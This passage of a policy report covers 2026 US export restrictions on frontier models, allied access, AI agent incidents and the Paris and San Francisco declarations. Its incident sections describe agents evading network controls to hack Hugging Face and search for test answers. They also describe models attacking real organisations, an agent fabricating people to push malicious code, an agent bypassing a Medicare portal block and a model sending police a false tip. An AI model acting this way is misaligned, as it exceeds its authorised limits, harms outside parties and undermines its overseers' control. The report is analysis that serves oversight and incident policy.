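On 1 July, the day after the order ended, Regnier said the Commission wanted to intensify its talks with Anthropic. An EU delegation was in the United States to plan a regular dialogue on technology, including frontier models and chips. But Regnier also said that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation," according to an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan.

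This position was sensible because weakening the AI Act in return for Mythos would have been a lasting concession for access that the Commerce Department could still withdraw. The EU can change its AI rules for its own reasons, and it amended the Act that same month. But the refusal left European defenders without the model while the talks continued.

In September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the EU got access to Mythos 5 after five months of negotiations. No export order blocked access during the last ten weeks of the negotiations. Anthropic may have been cautious, or it may still have wanted the US government's approval, since CNBC's sources said in July that officials were choosing who got the newest models.

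Britain seems to have said little in public about the order. Prime Minister Keir Starmer attended the G7 lunch. Britain had less reason to complain than the EU because UK AISI had been testing Mythos Preview since April, although the June order as worded would have cut off the institute's testers too. British companies had the same problem as companies elsewhere. SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* quoted a lawyer who said that chip controls usually set out restrictions in advance, so businesses can plan for them, whereas this order came with little notice.

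The United Arab Emirates asked to help make the rules. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should be included so that countries could apply "similar standards" instead of having them imposed. This would help with enforcement, because a government is more likely to check that its companies follow a rule it helped write. The difficulty for Washington is that anyone who helps write a hacking test also learns what it checks for.

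The order barred foreigners from Mythos 5 only ten days after Anthropic had extended Project Glasswing to more than 15 countries. Two weeks later Lutnick "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*), but he let only American organisations back in. The foreign expansion resumed after 30 June. A water company in one of those countries could reasonably use the model to find flaws, but it would be unwise to rely on having it during an attack.

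### Supply-chain partners without the models

In late June, while the order was still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica. They promised to help secure the minerals and equipment behind American AI while Washington kept its best models from them. The US government was also trying to sell models abroad. In March the U.S. Department of Commerce had invited groups of American companies to offer allies complete packages, from chips to models, according to its *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026). Three months later the department banned the export of two models to everyone.

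These policies don't strictly contradict each other. A country can be a reliable source of chemicals for chipmaking and still have banks or ministries that would let a powerful hacking tool leak. The United States could also argue that it was selling ordinary models and withholding only exceptional ones. But Fable 5 was a product for the general public, so foreign buyers could not know in advance which models counted as exceptional.

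Withholding models also makes the supply-chain pact harder to hold together. Japan and the Netherlands gave up sales to China when they joined the American controls on chip-making machines. They are less likely to make further sacrifices if they get no better access to AI than countries that gave up nothing. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen made a milder version of this argument at the G7 lunch when she spoke of "complementary strengths", according to The National (2026).

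In August the State Department started a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). Faster trade helps allies but doesn't give them access to models. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian developer Cohere told Axios that governments were deciding to join Pax Silica, work with American companies where they could, and "build around what we can't". Cohere sells an alternative to American models, so it has a commercial interest in that view.

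### Three ways to handle conflicting tests

Allies could coordinate their access restrictions in three ways, which differ most when a model fails one country's test and passes another's. Suppose American testers find that a new American model can break into a practice network and British testers find that it can't. Both teams may have worked competently but given the model different instructions, which is why the American, British and Singaporean institutes got different reading scores for the same model in 2024. Or one team may have tested the model without its safeguards, as CAISI often does, while the other tested the version on sale.

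**The supplier decides country by country.** If a model fails the American test but passes the British one, the United States still withholds it. If the results were reversed, Britain could keep the model off its own market, but someone elsewhere could still use it to attack British computers. This method is fast, keeps secret findings in one place, and lets the United States treat a careful ally better than a careless one. However, an ally can't tell whether it lost access because of a security finding or a trade dispute.

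**Allies apply a common list of conditions.** They might agree that only vetted organisations may use a model that fails a hacking test, and that those organisations must keep logs and report stolen accounts within a day. This is close to what Sharaf asked for. But if each country relies on its own test, a model could fail in America and pass in Britain, and a criminal could avoid vetting by opening an account in London. The list therefore has to specify whose result counts. It could treat a failure in any member country as binding everywhere for two weeks while the testers compare their methods.

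Under mutual recognition, each ally accepts the others' tests, so a developer could take one test instead of ten. If ten countries each tested a model for 30 days, one after another, the tests would take 300 days and the model might be out of date by the end. Under mutual recognition, the allies must still choose between recognising passes and recognising failures.

A developer can look for the most lenient tester if a model has to pass only one country's test. If any single failure blocks a model, one wrong result can keep a harmless model from everyone. The table shows how much the choice of rule matters when every country's test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the countries' errors are independent.

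| Rule | Dangerous models that get through | Harmless models held back |
|---|---|---|
| **One country's test decides for all** | 10% | 10% |
| **Two countries each follow their own test** | 19% available in at least one country | 19% missing from at least one country |
| **Two countries, one pass is enough** | 19% | 1% |
| **Two countries, both must pass it** | 1% | 19% |
| **Two countries, a third test settles a split** | 2.8% | 2.8% |
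| **Ten countries, one pass is enough** | 65% | Almost none |
| **Ten countries, all must pass it** | Almost none | 65% |

In a large group, accepting any member's pass works badly even if every member tests honestly, and so does giving every member a veto. A third test works much better than either rule, and the two countries would need it for only 18% of models. In practice the gain would be smaller unless the third team used different methods, and someone would have to name that team in advance.

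It is also easier for the United States to recognise a pass in a British test than a failure. Recognising a failure would mean holding back an American company's product because of a foreign laboratory's finding, and it is hard to imagine the Trump administration agreeing to that. A more realistic start would be for the United States to agree to retest, within a fixed time, any model that fails a British test.

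Rasser wants his proposed American review agency to lead eventually to mutual recognition with allies. That would require governments to compare their tests, but the United States had not published its framework. In May, two weeks before the order, the G7 (2026) digital ministers planned talks on the comparability of risk assessments. In October, after five months in which several new frontier models came out, they agreed to consider common methods, according to Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety*.

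Canada proposed a permanent body to evaluate models before release. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed this "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts in September, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The board, which had not been launched when Solomon spoke, would be based on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. Such a board could run the third test, but governments could still ignore the result.

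### Whether allies would build or buy elsewhere

Macron argued at Évian that broader access to Mythos was in America's interest, because nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Buyers could plausibly leave American AI in the long run, but switching is expensive.

Suppose the best American model is worth 100 a year to a company in Lyon, and the best alternative is worth 90. An 18-day shutdown costs the company about 5 if it has nothing else to use. Switching permanently costs 10 every year, so the company should switch only if it expects to lose the American model for more than 36 days a year. If it keeps the alternative ready as a spare, an 18-day shutdown costs about 0.5, plus the cost of maintaining the spare.

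This favours a second supplier over a complete break with American companies. But the example assumes the company can change models overnight, and a company that has built its product around a single model may need weeks to adapt it. For a government, when it loses access matters more than for how long, because losing its best defensive tool for a week during an attack could be worse than losing it for a month in peacetime.

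Building a model at home gives an ally the most control. The Commission plans AI "gigafactories", or very large computing centres, and has proposed laws to support European cloud, AI and chip companies. Critics say Europe remains years behind, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. A July column in Business Standard says that Mistral, the leading European developer, had recently lost a lot of ground. Europe would have to spend heavily for years to build models comparable to American ones, which its companies would still want in the meantime.

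A European model could be useful without being the best. If it were worth 90% as much to the company in Lyon as an American one, an American shutdown would take away 10% of what the company gets from AI instead of all of it. Europe would then have less to fear from a cut-off and could bargain more confidently over access. That seems a better reason to build a European model than the hope of overtaking American developers.

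### China considers limits of its own

Chinese open-weight models are the cheapest alternative for many buyers, but China may stop supplying new ones. The Business Standard column says China's commerce ministry met with large technology companies to discuss whether and how to restrict exports of their best models. Officials also wanted to limit who could invest in AI start-ups. A few months earlier, Chinese legal scholars had discussed a law that would let the government confine frontier models to domestic users or withhold them from the public.

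These were only discussions, and Moonshot AI still published Kimi K3's weights in late July. In the column's view, they suggest that China is worried about security, since it has used cheap models to extend its economic influence and would be giving up some of that influence. A desire to keep valuable companies and technology out of foreign hands would explain the limits on investment at least as well.

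If China did restrict its best models, American restrictions would become more effective, because users who lost an American model would have fewer alternatives. In the two-ally game, this would restore some of the security gain that outside suppliers take away. It would also leave America's allies more dependent on Washington. A company in Lyon that had moved to Kimi K3 to escape American export orders could keep running that version, but it might not be able to get the next one.

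## Break-ins by AI agents and the demand for stronger limits, July to October 2026

In July, developers began to discover that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during training or testing, though nobody had told them to. Several companies paused some of their work, and OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules. Washington's June export order had addressed a different problem, which was what foreign customers might do with a model.

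### The incidents

The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was the most serious. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack with their safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and searched for answers to the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

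The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems. Most of the intrusion at Hugging Face happened between 10 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

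OpenAI could have acted sooner, as one of its teams had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call let the test continue. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour independently, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review therefore did not cover the earlier warnings.

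OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported six runs in which Claude models had got into the systems of three real organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left them connected. In one case, the model reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, the model's malicious software ran on 15 outside systems.

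The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic found all three by 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic thinks the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a training failure. That explanation fits less well for the incident in which an older model, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was real and carried on. The newest model stopped when it realised its target was real, though Anthropic says three cases are too few to show that newer models behave better.

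UK AISI had a similar problem in a government laboratory. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking test on seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm. The actions took place between 25 and 28 July, and AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the actions.

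On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was looking for figures on medical spending when Australia's Medicare statistics portal refused it some information. The agent got around the block and reached non-public files, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

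Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was angrier about the delay in reporting the breach. OpenAI learned of it in August, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*, but did not tell the government until 10 September, 84 days after it happened. Services Australia took another five days to tell the country's cyber agency. Albanese also wanted to know why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later reported on emails and texts that revealed delays within the government too.

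Even a weak model can cause trouble. In a smaller case on 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder while practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions barred it from logging in or buying things, but not from filling in forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police system marked the tip as spam, so detectives never saw it.

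| | Incident | Developer or tester found it | Affected party told |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face** | 10–13 July | 19–20 July | By 21 July, after Hugging Face had found it |
| **Anthropic's three organisations** | From April | 24 July | 27 July, except one it had not reached |
| **UK AISI's tests** | 25–28 July | 28 July | GitHub, which hosted the project, before AISI published its report |
| **Medicare portal** | 18 June | August | 10 September |
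| **Philadelphia police** | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reported that Philadelphia's police called the 81-day delay "unacceptable". Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 of those days. In the Medicare case, OpenAI did not know for at least the first 44 of the 84 days. If OpenAI had been required to notify Australia within 72 hours of discovery, the government would have heard one to five weeks earlier. Better monitoring could have saved more time.

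### Would limits on customers have helped?

Limits on customers would not have prevented these incidents, because the developers and AISI were running the agents themselves and would have been on a list of approved users. On the day an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been offline for six days under an order meant to keep dangerous hacking ability away from foreigners.

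A review before release would probably have missed the Hugging Face case too, because the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) had already proposed compulsory reporting, but only for the period after deployment.

The safeguards companies use for customers might have helped if the companies had also used them internally. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did in the three break-ins. But OpenAI (2026) explained in its first account of the Hugging Face incident that it had intentionally left such protections off to measure what the models could do. Testers therefore need other protections, such as a network that is really closed and someone who can stop the test while it is running.

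The Medicare and Philadelphia cases are different because customers ask agents to look up statistics and fill in web forms every day. If agents behave this way for customers, limits on what they can do without permission could prevent harm. AISI found no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, but given the delays in the table, that is not very reassuring.

Stronger rules could also lead to more such incidents. A government that requires pre-release review has to run more hacking tests, and a competent public laboratory can lose control of one, as AISI did. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran. It has since begun adding live monitoring and tighter network limits.

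### When an incident should trigger a restriction

An incident has an advantage as a trigger over a compute threshold or a test score because it shows what a model has actually done. But the number of incidents depends on how people run their tests and how thoroughly they look for problems. AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one run in 12, while Anthropic found break-ins in about one in 23,500. AISI gave its agents internet access and counted a wider range of actions. Some of its agents also reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not independent. Comparing the two rates therefore gives almost no information about which models are more dangerous.

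Officials also need to know why an incident happened. Suppose they think a model has a 3% chance of being hazardous and would restrict it at 4%, one of the thresholds in the earlier two-period example. If a hazardous model is four times as likely as a safe one to cause such an incident, the incident raises the chance to about 11%, and they should restrict the model. But if the test was so badly set up that a hazardous model was only 1.2 times as likely as a safe one to cause the incident, the chance rises to about 3.6%, which is below the threshold. These numbers are invented, but the right decision can depend on whether Anthropic is right to blame the test rather than the model.

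Automatic penalties would discourage companies from testing thoroughly and from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its three break-ins only because it searched old records, and two of the victims had noticed nothing.

Other industries have faced this problem. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine safety-critical industries on questions such as which reports should be compulsory and whether the regulator should collect them. In American aviation, pilots can report mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate them, and they usually avoid a penalty for an accidental violation if they report it within ten days. A similar rule for AI developers would punish concealment much more severely than an honest mistake. It should not protect a company that keeps reporting the same mistake without fixing it.

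### Pauses and promises

The companies set the first limits themselves. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations in July and later paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also recorded a temporary halt in training.

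These pauses are evidence that companies will sometimes stop work without a government order. But they were short, and the companies decided when to end them. On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in training again got around the company's internet restrictions. OpenAI then announced a broader pause for its most capable models, according to the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India. Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The second pause therefore set OpenAI back more than the first, but it was needed because the earlier fixes had not been enough.

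On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these on its own, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators already inside a company could see a warning like the one on 27 June when it happens, whereas METR and Redwood arrived after the break-in and examined one week of it.

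Coordinating on speed is harder. Companies still have reason to fear slowing down alone, and those that agree to slow down together may break competition law. Government supervision would help with both problems, but Amodei's essay could not create it.

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, according to Reuters. It told Australia about the Medicare breach the next day. OpenAI may sincerely want rules that bind its competitors as well as itself, but it could have told the Australian government sooner without a new law.

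On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor could still be useful if a company lets it see internal test records and publish its findings. Anthropic discovered the false murder tip on 28 September, the day before the signing, and told the police on 7 October.

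### The federal definition of a control incident

On 16 October the US agencies NIST, the NSA and CISA, the cybersecurity agency, published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The guidance calls ordinary AI "super intelligence" because a recent executive order told federal agencies to use that term, as ExecutiveGov explains.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which:

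- an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed;
- those actions compromise rules or safeguards that the operator set, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task or keep people in charge.

An event can be a control incident even if it harms nobody outside the company. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

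The Hugging Face break-in clearly fits the definition. Anthropic's three cases probably do too, because its models were told to hack a simulated company and attacked real ones. The police tip is less clear, because it depends on whether one web form counts as "significant". The jailbreak that led to the June shutdown doesn't fit, because a person had directed the model. At a workshop in May, NIST had already suggested a separate category for misuse or malfunction, according to its *AI Incident Response*. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is also considering guidance on those cases.

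Some of the practices address the kinds of mistakes OpenAI made. According to the National Law Review, the agencies recommend that a company check its repaired controls before restarting, for example by replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. OpenAI finished rebuilding part of its test system on 8 July, and the agents regained internet access the same day. A replay might have revealed the problem before the agents reached Hugging Face.

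The agencies also want companies to tell affected parties and, once they have met their legal duties, to report control incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA. OpenAI could have sent such a report after the alarm on 27 June, about two weeks before the worst of the break-in. But OpenAI didn't think the alarm was serious enough to stop the test, so it might not have thought it worth reporting.

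Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the practices to become a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably. This could help victims in court, because American hacking law generally requires intent, which is hard to prove when an agent broke in against its developer's wishes. It would be easier for a victim to argue that the developer was careless, citing a federal practice the developer ignored. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over Hugging Face, and a non-profit group has sued the company, which says the lawsuit has no merit.

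The guidance offers less help to the organisations that agents break into. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga points out that many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days. Australia heard about the Medicare breach after 84 days. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, and some of the evidence may have been gone by then. Mitiga sells security services, so its executive has an interest in alarming potential victims, but the advice to keep logs for longer is inexpensive to follow.

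### What the law could do

The incidents that developers must report under California's SB 53 mostly involve deaths, injuries or catastrophic risks. The Medicare breach almost certainly doesn't qualify. The Hugging Face case might, under a clause about models that deceive their developer, if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Even then, the developer would report it to the state's emergency office, not to Hugging Face. The federal definition from October covers many more events, but nobody has to follow it. Combining it with California's duty to report would fill much of this gap.

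The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models and have the models restricted or withdrawn. It can also demand documents, test a model itself and require the provider to reduce a serious risk. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €1.2 billion, compared with SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation.

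These powers suit dangerous products better than dangerous experiments. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it probably doesn't cover the research model that led the break-in at Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part but was already on sale, so the Commission would have a better case for investigating it. Even if the Commission blocked sales of a model in Europe, the developer could still test it in California, and agents running on it there could still reach European computers.

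The EU meanwhile postponed its rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Amendments that took effect on 27 July moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The delay gives companies more time to prepare but leaves job applicants without the new protections for another 16 months. It did not affect the break-ins, because the high-risk rules cover how organisations use AI on people, not how developers contain their experiments.

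### The case against stronger limits

Trump rejected new guardrails in mid-September, writing that the only one AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Axios. At the end of the month he promised never to "stifle" AI. His position reflects the same worry about America's lead that had delayed his June order. OpenAI predicts that other developers' models, including open-source ones, will soon match the capabilities behind the July break-in, which gives that worry some support. If so, a long American pause might achieve little. Secure test networks, live monitoring and prompt notice take much less time than a pause, so the worry is a weak objection to them, although OpenAI admitted that its stricter controls slowed its research.

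Mark Zuckerberg suggested on 15 September that the industry didn't need to slow down together. According to the Indian broadcaster ETV Bharat, he pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Companies know their own systems best, and a common pause would also stop developers that had done nothing wrong. But Meta has said its models also hacked real systems during testing. Those incidents affected outsiders who had no say in when Meta or any other company stopped.

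Critics of new limits can also say that ordinary precautions worked. A spam filter caught the false tip, a volunteer rejected the malicious code, and Hugging Face stopped the intruders itself. No one is known to have been injured. This is a good reason not to shut down whole products over these incidents, but it is less reassuring about future ones, because AISI found that in several of its cases only human vigilance kept the attempt from succeeding.

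Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded instead that every defender needs broad access to AI. His company makes money from openly shared models, but its staff had also used their own open-source models to investigate and contain the break-in before they knew that OpenAI was responsible. OpenAI then added the company to its programme for trusted defenders. A government that limits capable models to approved users has to guess who will need them, and few people would have thought to include a Medicare statistics office or a murder tip line.

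## The Paris and San Francisco declarations, November and December 2026

In November 2026, two groups of governments signed declarations on AI six days apart. The Paris call for AI safety and security, of 9 November, is about frontier models, including how to test them and how to warn others when one goes wrong. The San Francisco declaration, of 15 November, is about protecting what developers need to build AI, from chips and software to ports and power supplies. France signed only the Paris call, and the United States signed only the San Francisco declaration.

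### Who signed

President Macron brought together about 50 people for the Paris call, some of them by video, including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. It is unclear which governments signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

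Those nine are exactly the governments whose leaders took part, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), so the Dutch page may reproduce the guest list. Alternatively, the other three may have signed late, since the call stayed open. But the Dutch list leaves out Sakana AI, a Japanese developer on Canada's list, which an updated list should still include. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, still counted six governments and ten companies that evening. Britain's own account of the meeting, the Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), does not mention signing, but Global News named Japan among the first supporters. It is therefore certain that six governments signed, but doubtful whether Britain and Japan did.

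The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google or Meta. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but neither the United States nor China signed.

The San Francisco list is clearer. The State Department's text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), lists the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates as signatories. All ten belong to Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain coalition. The EU, Germany and the Netherlands had joined the coalition in June, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026), but were not among the ten. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, expected those three and Sweden to sign the following week, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure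 AI supply chains* (2026). There seems to have been no announcement by early December that they had signed.

So either Britain and Japan signed both declarations in November or no government did. The texts allow a country to sign both, because a government can publish its test results and also guard its chip factories. The small overlap matters because most of the governments that control the supply of AI promised nothing about testing models, while most of those that promised to compare tests have little control over supply. The main exception among the latter is the Netherlands, home of ASML.

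### What the Paris signatories promised

Governments, researchers and developers agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They would focus particularly on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that escape human control. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to create a public repository for these results and possibly testing methods.

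A common format would help. If the three institutes that tested the same model in 2024 had published their settings in the same form, outsiders could have seen why their scores differed. But the signatories did not name anyone to run the repository or decide what counts as sensitive. A government is likely to withhold a finding that a model can break into a well-defended network, which is the result its allies would most want to see.

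The wording on incidents is softer. The signatories "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify serious incidents and of sharing timely information about them. They will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Signing this in June would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia before September that its agent had got into the Medicare portal.

Developers made a firmer commitment to have ways of shutting down the models they control, including during training and internal use, which covers tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI could already have stopped that test after the alarm on 27 June. The Paris call requires developers to be able to shut down their models but doesn't specify when they should do so.

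The shutdown promise also can't cover downloaded copies of an open-weight model. Developers only acknowledged the risk that people will remove such a model's safeguards, for example by "abliteration", which edits the parameters that make the model refuse requests. Several signatories publish open weights or host them for others, so a stronger promise would have affected their business.

Governments recognised a need to clarify who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders. The call doesn't establish, for example, whether a hospital in Oslo could sue an American developer whose AI agent shut the hospital down, or in which country. Governments did commit to giving whistleblowers confidential channels for reporting systemic risks without retaliation, which each could do on its own.

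The signatories also promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. How much this requires depends on the country. A developer selling a model in France already has duties under the EU's AI Act, but a developer has nothing to comply with in a country that has no such standards. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. The published copies also differ slightly. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) names verification among the urgent priorities, while the Canadian copy leaves it out.

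### What the San Francisco signatories promised

The American text calls AI "super intelligence", although a footnote says that some participants use the term to mean artificial intelligence. Its signatories agreed to protect sensitive technology whose theft or illicit transfer could help a hostile actor, including the goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains. They also agreed to protect the infrastructure those supply chains depend on, such as ports, power, communications and the digital platforms that coordinate them.

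They reaffirmed the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies". This is weaker than joint enforcement, because each country still writes its own rules and punishes its own offenders. Cooperation could help in a case like Toshiba–Kongsberg, where a shared investigation might have exposed the false paperwork sooner. But the declaration has no common list of controlled goods and no veto like CoCom's. Unlike the Wassenaar Arrangement, it doesn't require a member to report a sale that another member has refused. In the two-ally game, it gives each government some assurance about the other's intentions without reducing what either can gain by undercutting the other.

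The signatories also resolved to set up working groups. Five are under discussion, on policies that encourage innovation, AI adoption in key industries, supply chains, "safe harbors" and security hubs, and AI security. At the San Francisco meeting, governments discussed what the groups could deliver over the next six months (until about May 2027), according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026).

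| | Paris call | San Francisco declaration |
|---|---|---|
| **Signatories** | Six to nine governments, about ten companies and several civil society groups | Ten governments |
| **Main worry** | Misuse of frontier models and loss of control over them | Theft, smuggling, economic coercion and attacks on infrastructure |
| **Most concrete promise** | Published test results in a common format, and a way to shut down models | Working groups |
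| **Enforcement** | National authorities, where they have standards | Each member's own rules, with cooperation |
| **Deadlines and penalties** | None | None |
| **Limits on using a model** | None | None |

Neither declaration restricts the use of AI models or access to them. The Paris signatories want to reduce dangerous misuse, but they don't ban any particular use or set a capability level above which a developer must withhold a model. The San Francisco declaration doesn't mention frontier models, but its definition of sensitive technology is broad enough to include model weights. The US government could therefore cite it when asking partners to help enforce an American export control on a model.

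That would be awkward for the partners, because the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have cut off all nine of them, and nothing in the declaration protects them from another such order. The preamble recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but that phrase would be of little use to a government that lost access to a model. According to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*, Israel's account of the agreement stresses stopping leaks of sensitive know-how and reducing dependence on outside suppliers (the Israeli term for this is *Collaborative Sovereignty*). For most members, the outside supplier of frontier models is the United States.

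### The chip-access rule

On the day of the San Francisco signing, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, BIS, released a rule on access to advanced American AI chips. Tseng reported in The Epoch Times that the rule aims to stop companies headquartered in China and other countries of concern from accessing the chips through data centres in third countries.

A Chinese developer can avoid controls on chip shipments to China by training a model in a data centre in Southeast Asia or the Gulf, since only data then has to travel to and from China. A rule based on where a company is headquartered also covers its foreign subsidiaries, which a rule based on the location of the chips would miss.

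Enforcement is harder when a Chinese company's subsidiary rents time on chips in another company's data centre than when it buys chips for its own. A seller needs permission to deliver chips to the subsidiary, and BIS can refuse. The seller may have lawfully delivered rented chips to their owner years earlier, and only the data centre's operator can then find out who is using them. The legal basis for restricting rentals is also less certain, because BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

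An operator would also have to check who controls each account. About 1,000 A100 chips, a modest order for a large data centre, could reach the EU's compute threshold in a year, and far fewer of the newest chips would be needed. A customer could split that order among ten shell companies renting 100 chips each, which would look like ten small customers. A careful operator might still notice, because the chips would have to work closely together to train one model.

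The rule therefore relies on operators and governments outside the United States. Some of those governments, including the United Arab Emirates, signed the San Francisco declaration that day, and its promise to cooperate on enforcement may matter most for this rule. A country that didn't sign could attract the customers that the signatories turn away. The United States has more leverage than it had under the Wassenaar Arrangement, because a data centre caught renting to a banned company would probably have trouble buying its next generation of American chips.

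### Shenzhen and the objection to exclusive groups

China criticised the San Francisco declaration the day after the signing. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said countries should not draw ideological lines or form "exclusive groupings" on AI, and that everyone should develop and govern it together.

Pax Silica is exclusive, and its definition of sensitive technology seems written with China in mind, though the declaration does not name China. The ideological part of the complaint is weaker, since the ten signatories include both democracies and Gulf monarchies. They have more in common as suppliers of chips, capital or energy than in how they govern. China had also discussed in the summer restricting exports of its own best models. Its objection would be more convincing if it had joined the Paris call, which any government could sign.

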